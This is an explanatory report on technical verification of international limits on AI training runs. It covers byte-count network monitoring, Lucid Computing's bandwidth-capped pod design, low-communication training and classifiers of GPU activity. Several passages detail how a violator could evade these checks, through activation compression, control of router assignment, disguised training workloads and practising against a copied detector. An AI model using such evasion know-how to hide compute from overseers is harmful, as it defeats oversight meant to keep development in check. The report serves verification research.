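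A running total can miss traffic when the counter restarts. Prometheus treats any fall in a counter as a restart and resumes counting from the new value, so it loses whatever crossed the link between the last reading and the restart. With readings every 15 seconds, that could be almost 190 GB on this link. A verifier would therefore have to treat unexplained restarts as suspicious. The counter also has to be free of tampering, which the prototype could not guarantee because it ran as software on the prover's own machines.

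### Timing in seconds

Sarbakysh and Moskvin credit the detection of DiLoCo partly to its regular bursts, so their method uses some timing, but only over seconds and minutes. The five-minute average and the hourly alert are both based on byte counts, and neither requires the size or arrival time of any individual packet. The five-minute average gives the verifier an earlier warning, but the hourly total would also have exposed the run.

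The bursts were easy to see because each exchange in basic DiLoCo involves the whole model at once. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* explains that basic DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not peak traffic. Even at the link's full speed, 16 GB takes 1.3 seconds to cross. Zhang and colleagues found that 90 percent of bursts in Facebook's ordinary traffic lasted no more than 200 microseconds. Studying bursts that short requires microsecond readings, but detecting model exchanges on a link like this one does not.

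A burst pattern is also easy to remove. Douillard and colleagues spread the traffic out by dividing the model into fragments and exchanging one at a time while training continues. If Sarbakysh and Moskvin's violator had spread the same 100 GB evenly over 5,000 seconds, the graph would have shown a flat line at 20 MB per second. A detector looking for spikes would have found nothing, but the byte count would still have been 20 times too high. In simulations by Douillard and colleagues of models with 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, their best method kept the chips computing 95 percent of the time with 1 to 5 gigabits per second between groups. That is at least 125 MB per second, well over a hundred times the threshold.

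The experiment provides almost no evidence about packet-level monitoring, and its packet counts are hard to interpret. During training, the monitor reported about 100,000 packets per second at 2 GB per second, an average of 20,000 bytes per packet. A standard Ethernet packet carries about 1,500. The servers were probably counting large blocks of data before the network card split them into packets. Measuring the real packet sizes would require recording traffic on the cable.

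### From four chips to a data center

Sarbakysh and Moskvin are fairly confident in their conclusions but less confident in the details, and they discuss the limitations at length. The most obvious limitation is scale, since their boundary enclosed two chips, while a production copy of a large model may occupy dozens of chips on many servers. They did not measure inference with a model copy split across the boundary, or use common techniques for serving models efficiently, such as KV caching.

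The trained models were small, and it is unclear whether byte thresholds would work better or worse with larger ones. A larger model has larger updates, which are harder to hide under a fixed allowance. At 2 GB per hour, sending one uncompressed update for the 405-billion-parameter Llama would take about 17 days. But a pod serving a model of that size also handles more lawful traffic than these two servers did, so the allowance would have to be higher than 2 GB per hour.

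No production traffic passed through the monitor. Data centers use much of their computing time for experiments that are neither final training runs nor customer service, and some AI chips do other scientific work, such as weather simulation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither kind of work. If such work sends large volumes of data between servers, the alerts will fire on lawful users, but the experiment did not measure how often. The monitor also did not cover every route out of a server. It watched the main Ethernet card and the connections inside each machine, but not the separate networks that administrators use.

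The experiment tests only one basic low-communication method for the violator, with one interval between exchanges. It includes neither reinforcement learning nor LoRA, a technique that trains only a small fraction of a model's weights. If a violator trained one percent of the 8 billion parameters and exchanged updates every 500 steps, each update would take about 160 MB at two bytes per value. Twelve such updates would fit under the hourly alert, but whether training so few weights could produce a model that treaty parties should worry about is an open question.

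## Traffic shaping: a byte cap combined with memory and routing limits

A byte cap tight enough to slow low-communication training by itself also blocks services that send pictures. Lucid Computing's 2026 design instead lets each pod move 125 MB per second in each direction, a thousand times what Scher and Thiergart suggest for their pods. To compensate for the looser cap, it limits how much memory a pod has and prevents the pod's owner from choosing which pod receives a message.

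Lucid aims to deter the pre-training of models much larger than the largest one an agreement lets anyone serve, not to ban all large training runs. (Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a model learns from general text.) In the worked example, the largest permitted model has 6 trillion parameters, which is Lucid's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Fable, and the violator wants to train one with 60 trillion. Lucid estimates that the violator would need at least 350 times as many chip-hours as an unrestricted developer.

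That figure warrants caution. Lucid develops verification systems and would benefit if governments adopted this one. Nobody had built or attacked the design when Lucid published it. An AI research tool based on Claude generated the cost analysis, which has "empirical" in its title but consists entirely of calculations. The calculations are simple enough to repeat, and the main results follow from the assumptions, but some of those assumptions are harder to accept.

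### How the design restricts a pod

A pod should have the hardware to serve the largest permitted model efficiently and little more. Lucid's example is NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack whose 72 chips together have 13.4 TB of fast memory, with another 17 TB attached to the rack's ordinary processors. At one byte per parameter, the permitted model takes up 6 TB, which leaves about 7 TB of fast memory for users' conversations. Lucid would also cap the rack's disk storage, because a violator could use disks as slow extra memory.

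Lucid bases the bandwidth cap on the most that an honest pod could send and receive. A rack running at full speed reads up to 450,000 prompt tokens per second. At about four bytes of text per token, that is 1.8 MB per second, or 5 to 6 MB per second with a generous allowance for packaging. Prompts full of images could raise inbound traffic to between 30 and 60 MB per second. Outbound traffic is 1 to 2 MB per second for text and perhaps 10 MB per second for services that return long lists of numbers. The cap of 1 gigabit per second (125 MB per second), averaged over a minute, is therefore at least twice the heaviest load Lucid expects. With the 250 bytes of packaging per token that Cankaya estimates, a rack producing 100,000 tokens per second would send 25 MB per second, which is also well under the cap.

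A router sends each user request to a randomly chosen pod out of at least 100. Pods cannot contact one another and receive data only through the router. A violator who wanted pods to cooperate would have to disguise the data passed between them as user requests. The violator could collect each pod's output, because replies go back to whoever sent the request, but could not choose which pod received the data next. The router does not record or analyze requests, so the verifier never needs to see what users wrote.

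All of this depends on the pods having no undeclared connections. Lucid proposes cameras, special server enclosures, random spot checks and countermeasures against wireless equipment, but leaves a complete security analysis for later.

Honest operators would have to change how they work. A pod could only answer requests, so a model would have to rely on software outside the pod to search the web or run a program. The result would come back as a new request, probably to a different pod, which would have no record of the conversation and would have to process the whole text again. Suppose a model makes 50 such calls while its conversation grows steadily to 100,000 tokens. The pods would process about 2.5 million tokens, 25 times as many as a single pod that kept the conversation in memory. Lucid includes this repetition in its traffic estimate but acknowledges that the effect of random routing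 on performance needs more research. The burden could be considerable for services built around long-running agents.

### Why memory matters

Training a model takes far more memory than serving it. For every parameter, the chips also store a gradient and the running averages that determine the size of the next adjustment. The total is usually about 16 bytes per parameter, but Lucid assumes a violator could manage with 8. At 8 bytes, a 60-trillion-parameter model would need 480 TB. One copy would fill 36 of the racks if the violator used only the chips' own memory, or 16 if it also used the memory attached to the CPUs.

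This undermines low-communication methods such as DiLoCo, in which each group of chips can train separately only because it holds a full copy of the model. Here, each copy would have to span at least 16 pods, so training would send data over the capped links even between exchanges with other groups. DiLoCo would still reduce the traffic between copies, but most of the traffic would now be within a copy.

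The violator could leave the model's parameters spread across the pods and send them between pods as needed. Lucid calculates that each pod would then have to receive about 120 TB per training step, which would take 11 days under the cap, while the computation would take about nine seconds. Splitting the model by layers requires much less communication, because each pod keeps its own layers, or "stage", and only activations and their gradients cross the links. Lucid finds that both DiLoCo and SWARM, a method designed for training over slow and unreliable connections, end up using this arrangement when no pod can hold the model.

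### The cost formula

Lucid compares how fast a pod could train without restrictions with how fast the capped links could supply it with data:

cost multiple = T × 2(S − 1) × b ÷ (f × β)

T is the number of tokens per second each pod could process in unrestricted training, S is the number of stages, and b is the number of bytes per crossing. f is the share of deliveries that reach a useful pod, and β is the cap in bytes per second.

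The value of T comes from the rack's speed, which Lucid assumes is 2.88 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in training. The 60-trillion-parameter model is a mixture of experts that uses about 4 trillion parameters for each token. Training takes about six operations per parameter used, or 2.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per token. Dividing the rack's speed by the FLOP per token gives 12,000 tokens per second.

Sixteen stages have 15 boundaries, and each token's data crosses every boundary once in each direction, making 30 crossings. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) counts crossings the same way. Each crossing carries 16,384 two-byte values, or 32,768 bytes, so the total is about 983,000 bytes per token.

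The router then sends most messages to pods that can't use them. If each pod holds one sixteenth of the model, a message sent to a random pod has a one in 16 chance of reaching the stage that needs it. Each token therefore uses about 15.7 MB of inbound capacity. At 125 MB per second, the links can support only about 8 tokens per second per pod, which is about 1,500 times slower than the 12,000 in unrestricted training. Fourfold compression of the activations would reduce this factor to about 370, which is the basis for Lucid's claim of at least 350.

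Lucid gives the example of a training run of about 10²⁷ FLOP, which would normally occupy 440 racks for three months. At a multiple of 370, the same run would occupy 10,000 racks (720,000 chips) for about four years. Lucid values that chip time at $50 billion to $100 billion.

The formula also shows that the cap does little without the memory limit. If the whole model fits in one pod, S is 1, there are no crossings, and the multiple is zero, so this kind of traffic does not slow the run at all. A larger model even helps the violator when memory is plentiful. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) credits the SWARM work with the "square-cube law", according to which computation grows with the cube of a model's width and communication only with the square. On a link of fixed speed, a wider model therefore loses proportionally less time to communication.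 Limited memory reverses this. Doubling the model's size halves T but roughly doubles both the number of crossings and the number of deliveries needed for each useful one, so the multiple roughly doubles.

### How sensitive the result is

The table applies the formula with one change at a time. The columns differ in how much the violator compresses the activations.

| Assumption | No compression | Fourfold | Hundredfold |
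|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid's example, 16 stages | 1,500 | 370 | 15 |
| Only the chips' own memory, 36 stages | 7,900 | 2,000 | 80 |
| Cap of 10 gigabits per second | 150 | 37 | 1.5 |
| Half the training speed per rack | 750 | 190 | 7.5 |
| Target of 12 trillion parameters | 300 | 75 | 3 |
| 75 TB of memory per pod | 240 | 60 | 2.4 |
| No losses from random routing | 94 | 24 | about 1 |

Raising the cap tenfold divides the multiple by ten, so Lucid recommends that verifiers base the cap on the traffic of honest services, not on the speed of ordinary network equipment. Lowering the cap would strengthen the design. If most pods served only text, a cap of about 12 MB per second would still be twice what they need, and the multiple would be ten times higher.

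The row for 12 trillion parameters describes a violator who wants a model only twice the permitted size. It assumes the model uses the same fraction of its parameters for each token and passes equally large activations between stages. One copy would need four pods instead of 16, and a random delivery would be useful almost a third of the time. With fourfold compression, the multiple falls to about 75, below the hundredfold slowdown that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* aims for. Lucid acknowledges that smaller targets weaken the deterrent and proposes that verifiers recalculate the limits for them.

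Newer hardware makes the memory limit harder to maintain. According to the specifications Wccftech reproduces, the Vera Rubin rack, which succeeds the GB200, has 20.7 TB of memory on its chips and 54 TB attached to its processors. At the training speed of the older rack, the extra memory would reduce the multiple from 1,500 to about 240. A faster rack would have a higher multiple, but only because it could do more without the restrictions. Under the cap, each pod could process about 49 tokens per second instead of 8, so the violator would finish about six times sooner. A verifier would have to limit the memory in each new generation of racks, even if buyers wanted that memory for serving models.

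The row for half the training speed reflects a possible error in Lucid's favor. Lucid starts from a peak of 720 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the GB200 rack. NVIDIA lists the same peak for the newer GB300 rack and notes that it applies "with sparsity", a mode in which the chips skip some arithmetic involving zeros. If the GB200 figure has the same condition, ordinary training would run at about half the speed Lucid assumes, and the multiple would fall from 370 to about 190. But the violator would not finish any sooner, because the links would still deliver data at the same rate.

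### Compressing the activations

Lucid bases its fourfold compression on 2022 experiments that fine-tuned models of up to 1.5 billion parameters (trained them further after pre-training). It also considers combining eightfold compression with an unusually narrow model, which would lower the multiple to about 140, but calls both unproven at this scale. Other researchers had already reported much stronger compression.

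In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) compress the data passing between stages up to a hundredfold. They restrict parts of the model so that its activations vary along only a few directions, and each stage sends just the position along those directions. The receiving stage can rebuild the full activations exactly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model across four regions over the internet and report that it learned as well as models trained with data-center connections. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) notes that a public training run has since used the method, and calls this style of distributed training "now well established".

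But in a later comparison, *ResBM*, Aboudib, Brady and colleagues (2026) trained for longer and found that every method they tested, including their own, made the model worse at predicting text. In a reproduction of the public 8-billion-parameter run, with roughly hundredfold compression, their method ended with a loss 0.15 nats higher than uncompressed training, and the method of Ramasinghe and colleagues ended 0.19 nats higher. A gap of 0.15 nats means the model gave the correct next token roughly 14 percent less probability. In smaller models split into 8 or 16 stages, the newer method's gap was 0.24 to 0.30 nats, but it did not keep growing as training continued.

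If hundredfold compression worked for a 60-trillion-parameter model, Lucid's multiple would drop to about 15, far below a floor of 350. The reference run would take 10,000 racks about two months instead of four years. But the experiments do not show that a violator could achieve this, because the largest model tested was 7,500 times smaller than the one in Lucid's example and the stages had stable connections to one another. Lucid's multiple also compares runs with the same model and number of tokens, so it does not include the extra training a violator would need to make up for lost quality.

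A run can also remain very slow after compression. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* gives an example in which a twentyfold reduction still left 1.9 seconds of communication for every 0.1 seconds of computation. Even so, the headline figure depends more on the compression assumption than on any other. Lucid lists "extreme activation compression" among the developments that could weaken the design, and fourfold compression is too little to serve as a worst case.

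### Who assigns pods to routers

Random routing multiplies the violator's costs about sixteenfold in Lucid's example, but only if the auditors control which pods each router serves. If the prover could make the assignment, which Lucid considers the most important remaining risk, much of the penalty could disappear. Lucid estimates that the total multiple would then be between 90 and 220 without compression and as low as 25 with it. At hundredfold compression, the formula gives about 1, so the cap would no longer slow the run.

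Lucid therefore recommends that auditors assign the pods at random and regularly reassign them the same way. After each reassignment, a violator trying to regain its advantage would have to move 14 to 30 TB per pod over the capped link, which would take 30 to 70 hours. Lucid regards weekly reassignment as a heavy burden on such a violator, but auditors would probably have to reassign the pods more often, because even 70 hours is only about 40 percent of a week, a small loss compared with a sixteenfold penalty.

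The routing penalty is also less well established than the count of crossings. Lucid argues that no method of packaging or relaying the data can avoid the penalty, but calls this result "heuristic" and does not prove it.

### Plans for a test

Lucid Computing has announced a test but has not published any test results. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute, using two servers with eight H100 chips each. The setup will include a traffic shaper and randomized routing. The institute will direct an independent team that tries to defeat the system, and Lucid will not see the test plan in advance. The team's targets include hidden network routes and flooding. Lucid and the institute have both committed to publishing negative results.

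Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) reports that Lucid closed a funding round in November 2026 and set aside part of the money for a verification cluster. The article says Lucid plans to use the new money for deployments with AI developers and data-center operators.

The 16-chip test could show whether an attacker can get around the shaper or the router. It could not confirm a 350x multiple, because that figure depends on a model that fills at least 16 racks and on routers that each serve 100 or more pods. Lucid describes scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips as an unsolved problem.

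### Training that the design does not cover

Lucid's estimates do not apply to models that fit in one pod, to fine-tuning, or to reinforcement learning inside a pod. Lucid leaves these cases to a second phase, in which the verifier would re-run samples of the computation. The gap is large because a GB200 rack has enough memory, at 8 bytes per parameter, to train a model of about 3.8 trillion parameters, more than nine times the size of Llama 3.1 405B. A violator could also take an existing model and spend months improving it at particular tasks without sending anything to another pod.

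The cap and router probably would not prevent such a run from expanding efficiently to many pods, although Lucid Computing maintains that they would. When every pod holds the whole model, any pod can use any update, so random routing wastes very little. That leaves only the cap to limit expansion, and it does so loosely. At four bits per value, an update for the 405-billion-parameter Llama is about 200 GB and crosses the link in 27 minutes. If copies of the model can train separately for that long without losing much quality, a violator could combine hundreds of pods and exceed a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with a model small enough to fit in one pod. The design is therefore better suited to a treaty that limits the size of new models than to one that limits training computation.

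## Low-communication training and reinforcement learning: much computation, few bytes

The strongest objection to byte counts is that the ratio of computation to bytes depends on the training method. A developer can send fewer bytes by running more steps between exchanges and describing each update less precisely. The minimum byte count that the exclusion argument relies on therefore falls whenever someone finds a method that needs fewer bytes for the same computation.

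### How DiLoCo saves bytes

Most later methods follow the pattern of DiLoCo, from 2023. Every group of chips starts with the same parameters and trains on its own share of the text for a set number of steps, using an ordinary optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes). Each group then subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The groups average these differences, and a second, "outer" optimizer applies the average to the old parameters as if it were one large gradient. All groups copy the result and begin the next round. The outer optimizer has momentum, meaning it carries over part of its previous change. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, this produces a much better model than averaging the parameters.

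The average traffic in each direction is

average traffic = P × s ÷ (H × t)

where P is the number of parameters, s is the number of bytes sent per parameter, H is the number of steps between exchanges and t is the number of seconds per step. The formula assumes that a pod sends one update and receives one combined update in each exchange. If N sites instead pass their updates around a ring, the traffic is 2(N − 1)/N times as large, which approaches double for many sites.

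### What the documented runs achieved

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) say in *Covenant-72B* that their training run was the largest of this kind as of March 2026. Up to 20 participants at a time, most with eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. They trained separately for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. The chips were therefore computing 94.5 percent of the time.

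To compress its updates, each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, using two bits for each value and 12 for its position. That averages 0.22 bits per parameter. Each participant stored what it had not sent and added most of it to the next update, so that small changes could accumulate until they were large enough to send.

At these settings an update takes about 2 GB, and a participant sends an average of 1.55 MB per second, not far above the 1 MB per second threshold in the four-GPU test. Incoming traffic was much heavier, because each participant downloaded everyone else's update. With 20 participants, that comes to about 37 GB per round, or 29 MB per second. (These volumes do not fit the reported 70 seconds, because sending 2 GB at the upload speed that Lidin and colleagues assume would take more than two minutes.) The outgoing rate was low partly because eight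 chips needed 40 seconds for each step. A pod of 72 such chips could take the same steps nine times as fast, and would then send nine times as many bytes per second.

The finished model did about as well as older models of similar size trained in ordinary data centers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1 percent, against 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained on almost twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6 percent against Llama's 84.3. The models trained on different data, so these scores cannot isolate the effect of sending fewer bytes, but they do show that low-communication training can produce a capable model.

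Google's experiments isolate the effect better, at a smaller scale. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* compares the method with ordinary training on the same data, using eight groups that exchange each part of the model every 24 steps. At 9 billion parameters, the low-communication model averaged 68.0 percent on text tests, compared with 67.8 for ordinary training. On vision tests it averaged 55.3 against 56.2 and scored slightly lower on six of the seven. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Acker and colleagues in which a variant of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training.

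*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a separate trial in which Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. Those links can carry 250 to 625 MB per second, so this run is better evidence about training across distant sites than about training under a strict cap.

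The table compares three runs against ordinary training that sends two-byte gradients at every step. INTELLECT-1 is an earlier run over the internet (2024) that Lidin and colleagues use for comparison. The values in the last column are calculated by simple arithmetic.

| Run | Parameters | Steps between exchanges | Bits sent per parameter | Reduction in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 100 | 8 | 200-fold |
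| Google, compressed updates | 2 billion | 24 | 4 | 96-fold |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 30 | 0.22 | 2,200-fold |

All three runs are within the 10,000-fold reduction that Scher and Thiergart allowed for, but Covenant-72B's reduction is within a factor of five of that limit. Scher and Thiergart imagined 100 steps between exchanges and hundredfold compression. Covenant-72B exchanged updates more often and, measured against four-byte values, compressed them more (146-fold).

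Compression also gives a verifier reason to be wary of any supposed minimum for communication. In Google's tests on a 2-billion-parameter model, rounding each value to four bits raised the loss, the measure of prediction error, by only 0.09 percent. Rounding to two bits raised it by 32 percent, and to one bit by 83 percent. Covenant's participants sent about a twentieth of four bits per parameter by choosing which changes to send, although Google's results alone might have suggested that four bits was close to the limit.

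There are still good reasons not to extrapolate from these runs to the largest models. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly one two-hundredth of a 10²⁶ threshold. A single recent 72-chip pod could do that in about 20 days without exchanging data with other pods. A run at the threshold would need dozens of pods, and splitting training across more groups can make the model worse. When Google went from eight groups to 16 with its 2-billion-parameter model, the average vision score fell from 37.6 to 33.6, although the researchers expect larger models and more data to reduce the drop. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a method for models larger than Covenant-72B, with more than 100 billion parameters.

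### Choosing a cap

Suppose a verifier wants to know whether a cap would stop several pods from jointly training a 671-billion-parameter model, the size of DeepSeek-R1. If the pods send one byte per parameter every 500 steps, and each step takes 10 seconds, traffic averages 671 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ 5,000 seconds, or about 134 MB per second in each direction.

A cap of 1 MB per second would make each exchange last almost eight days, while the computation between exchanges takes 83 minutes. The pods would have to pause for most of the transfer or train separately for 67,000 steps. Under Lucid Computing's cap of 125 MB per second, the exchange would take 89 minutes. If the pods kept computing during the exchange, the run would lose only about 7 percent of its speed.

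The next table shows results under different assumptions. In the last two columns, a number above 1 is roughly the slowdown under that column's cap, provided the pods overlap communication with computation and do not change their method. A number below 1 means the cap would not slow the run.

| Assumptions | Bytes per parameter | Steps between exchanges | Average each way | Relative to 1 MB/s | Relative to 125 MB/s |
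|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 500 | 134 MB/s | 134 | 1.07 |
| Half the bytes | 0.5 | 500 | 67 MB/s | 67 | 0.54 |
| More frequent exchanges | 1 | 100 | 671 MB/s | 671 | 5.4 |
| Google's interval and four-bit values | 0.5 | 24 | 1,400 MB/s | 1,400 | 11 |
| Covenant's interval and compression | 0.027 | 30 | 61 MB/s | 61 | 0.49 |
| Covenant's compression, rare exchanges | 0.027 | 500 | 3.7 MB/s | 3.7 | 0.03 |

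Every row assumes 10-second steps. With 20-second steps, all the rates would halve, so a verifier who sets a cap also needs an estimate of the pods' speed.

The Covenant row is the most worrying for a loose cap. Its settings have already produced a usable model, though one about a ninth of this size, and need only half of Lucid's 125 MB per second. Lucid's memory limit would not help, since a rack can hold a model of this size. At 1 MB per second, the same settings would still slow training 61-fold.

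The last row is a stress test that assumes Covenant's compression works with 500 steps between exchanges. Nobody has shown this in these runs, and Lidin and colleagues say that exchanging every 100 steps already reduces quality somewhat. If it did work, a cap of 1 MB per second would slow the run less than fourfold, and Scher and Thiergart's stricter limit would slow it about 29-fold.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder to detect

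During reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug, and generating these attempts is inference. The developer adjusts the parameters only after a program or another model has scored the attempts. A pod that generates attempts takes in and sends out text, just as it does when it answers customers, so byte counts cannot distinguish the two activities.

Clymer (2026), in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, argues that limits on communication might therefore do little to slow AI development. Clymer estimates that reinforcement learning might continue "at a similar efficiency as before" and that the verification systems prototyped so far would hardly slow training. Clymer reached this view after about a week's work and offers no experiment or percentage to support it. Part of the argument assumes that a government could hide some of its chips.

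The basic point does not depend on hidden chips. If a cap slows only the exchange of gradients, then

overall slowdown = f + (1 − f) × m

where f is the share of the run's time that would go to inference without the cap, and m is the slowdown of the rest. Suppose m is 100, the target that Scher and Thiergart suggest. A run with no inference would take 100 times as long, so three months would become 25 years. If inference took 90 percent of the time, the run would take about 11 times as long, or a little under three years. At 99 percent it would only double, to six months.

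These shares are illustrative, and the formula leaves out the time needed to deliver new parameters to the pods. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also consider a different worry, that a violator could simply train for longer. They reply that reasonable limits would slow training by a prohibitive amount, perhaps a hundredfold. That reply works for pre-training, but the formula makes it much weaker for a run that consists mostly of inference. They acknowledge this gap and leave open whether reinforcement learning under a cap could make a model significantly more capable.

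If the treaty's FLOP threshold covers only the computation that adjusts parameters, most of a reinforcement learning run may not count toward it. If the threshold also covers generating the model's attempts, the verifier has to measure computation that leaves no distinctive trace in the byte count.

### What still has to cross the link

The pods that generate attempts need the model's latest parameters, or the model will learn from the attempts of an older version of itself. Clymer says developers currently update these parameters every few minutes. For a model of 671 billion parameters at one byte each, an update every five minutes would send 2.2 GB per second into each pod, which is 18 times Lucid's cap and far above the traffic of a text service.

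How much protection this gives depends on how late the updates can arrive. Clymer thinks a delay of a few hours is probably acceptable, partly because attempts are taking longer to generate. If that is right, Lucid's cap of 125 MB per second would be no obstacle, since a full update would take 89 minutes. At 1 MB per second it would take almost eight days, and at Scher and Thiergart's 125 KB per second about two months. LoRA, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin say might erase much of the difference between training and inference, would make the updates smaller. If it changed one percent of this model's weights, the update would be 6.7 GB and would cross a 1 MB per second link in under two hours.

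A strict cap's exception for loading models could also let new parameters through at full speed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending the parameters first to a server that the verifier trusts, which would check that the pod is allowed to have them. An approved list of models would be a strong barrier to reinforcement learning, since every adjustment produces a model that is not on the list. This check would go beyond counting bytes, because the server has to examine what it receives. Developers who lawfully update their models would also need a way to get each new version approved.

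Model size provides a separate defense, as in Lucid's analysis of a 60-trillion-parameter model. If the model is too large for one pod, even generating attempts involves passing activations between pods for every token. This is a good defense for models well beyond a pod's capacity, but it does not help with the 671-billion-parameter example or anything else that fits in a modern rack. Software can also fit larger models into the same hardware. Covenant's participants fitted a 72-billion-parameter model into eight chips partly by moving optimizer data out of the chips' memory when it was not needed.

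Verifiers can also tighten a cap as training methods improve. Lowering it from 125 MB per second to 125 KB per second would offset a thousandfold saving in communication. The cap could not go much lower, because honest services need some bandwidth. Clymer estimates from Google's published token counts that a rack of about 100 chips takes in roughly 20 KB of text per second on average, and puts the lowest practical limit near 100 KB per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate 1.4 MB per second for a busy 72-chip pod. The estimates are far apart mainly because Clymer averages over a whole fleet, while Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume that every chip is serving at high speed. A limit based on the fleet average would slow the busiest pods.

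No known law keeps training traffic above this floor. Clymer points out that a gradient depends on the text that produced it, and that the text may be a million times smaller, so in principle the update could shrink to the size of the text. But a pod that received only the text would have to repeat the other pod's computation to recover the gradient, so the pods would gain nothing by dividing the work. A useful method has to save bytes without making the receiver redo the calculation, and how much traffic such methods can save is an empirical question. Clymer expects that, with current algorithms, stricter checks on what pods compute or keep in memory would probably delay training by at least a year, and in a later edit calls such checks feasible at short notice.

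## Classifier experiments: one-second counters and fine timing

Byte thresholds on network links cannot detect training that stays inside a pod, or reinforcement learning that spends most of its time generating text. A verifier might do better with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new readings into categories. Researchers have tried classifiers on coarse signals, such as a chip's power draw measured once a second, and on much finer ones, such as delays on the links between chips. Several score above 90 percent on their own test data. The scores' value to a verifier depends on what that data contained, and the tests of network timing did not include anyone trying to hide a training run.

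### Nine counters, read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already report. These are the share of time the processor is busy, the share of time the memory is busy, memory used, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the bytes sent and received over PCIe, the link between a chip and the rest of its server. Reading these once a second does not measurably slow the chip, whereas a profiler, which records what each small program on the chip is doing, can add 12 to 53 times the original running time.

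The data came from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Almost half of the training runs were designed to look like something else. The average run lasted under three minutes.

The software cuts each recording into 30-second windows and calculates 166 statistics for each, including averages, swings and repeating rhythms. A random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote, then decides whether the window shows AI work. If it does, a second forest decides between training and inference. The second forest uses only the shape and rhythm of the readings and ignores absolute levels, such as watts, because a snapshot of the chip's activity can make other work look like training. In a separate trial, 101 of 286 tasks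 that involved no training had the same ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic as training does.

The classifier labelled 98.2 percent of windows correctly. It identified 98.9 percent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the non-training windows. Accuracy was almost the same with windows of only five seconds.

This is strong evidence that coarse readings can identify training on a single server, but weak evidence about byte counts. Only two of the nine counters measure bytes, and the headline result does not separate their contribution from that of power or memory. PCIe counters also miss traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between chips. Most of the traffic that matters for a large run crosses NVLink or the network between servers. Rahman and Tajdari say their classifier learned to recognize NVLink traffic in multi-chip training. Since none of the nine counters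 records that traffic, the classifier must have detected its side effects, such as a processor repeatedly pausing to wait for data.

The classifier also detects only whether a chip is training, while verifying a treaty on large runs requires knowing whether thousands of chips are training the same model. A flagged chip may be doing small, lawful training. If a pod is generating attempts for reinforcement learning, "inference" is the correct label even though the pod is contributing to a training run.

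### What a 3 percent false alarm rate means

At a false alarm rate of 3.06 percent, 10,000 windows of innocent work produce about 306 false alarms. A pod of 128 chips, with each chip checked every 30 seconds, would generate 10,000 windows in 39 minutes and more than 11,000 false alarms a day.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common training is. In the test data, where most runs were training, 97.4 percent of alarms were correct. If only 100 windows in 10,000 were training, the classifier would catch 99 of them and wrongly flag 303 of the other 9,900, so about three in four alarms would be false.

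A sensible verifier would check whether a chip sets off alarms much more often than chips doing only lawful work, rather than act on one window. This works well if the errors are random, because they average out over a day. But it seems more likely that they come from particular kinds of lawful work, in which case the check works badly. An image service that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in later windows too. Rahman and Tajdari did not test the busy services with many simultaneous users that fill real data centers, so the figure there may be higher or lower than theirs.

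The verifier can also use the "anytime-valid" test from *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit no matter how often the verifier checks the results. Using a power meter outside the chips, this test detected most of the training runs hidden in declared inference within a day, a delay that matters little for a run that lasts months. But the method is designed to detect synchronous training, in which the chips take each step together, and it may be less effective against groups of chips that train separately for long periods.

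### Disguised training

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari also invented ways to disguise training, measured how many got past the classifier, and retrained it on the new examples. The table gives the share of disguised training that the classifier detected. For the last column, the classifier was trained on other disguises but not on the one being tested.

| General type of disguise | Trained only on ordinary work | Trained on other disguises |
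|---|---|---|
| Changing how hard or when the chip works | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory, or imitating other work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combining several methods on one chip | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading the disguise over several chips | 72–100% | 100% |
| Exploiting knowledge of an earlier classifier | not tested | 43–87% |

A classifier trained only on honest examples is easy to fool. Adding disguised examples to the training data helps a great deal, even against disguises the classifier hasn't seen, and it caught a particular disguise every time once it had trained on examples of it. A verifier should therefore expect to miss a really new method the first time and catch it later, but this depends on someone labeling the first case, which nobody will do in practice.

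Evasion was hardest to detect when the evader could study an earlier version of the classifier. Detection averaged 87 percent when this evader trained a whole model and 43 percent when the evader used LoRA to train only a small part of it. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the detector from the regulator. It may be more likely than that comparison suggests, since a state could build a similar detector from published work and practice against it.

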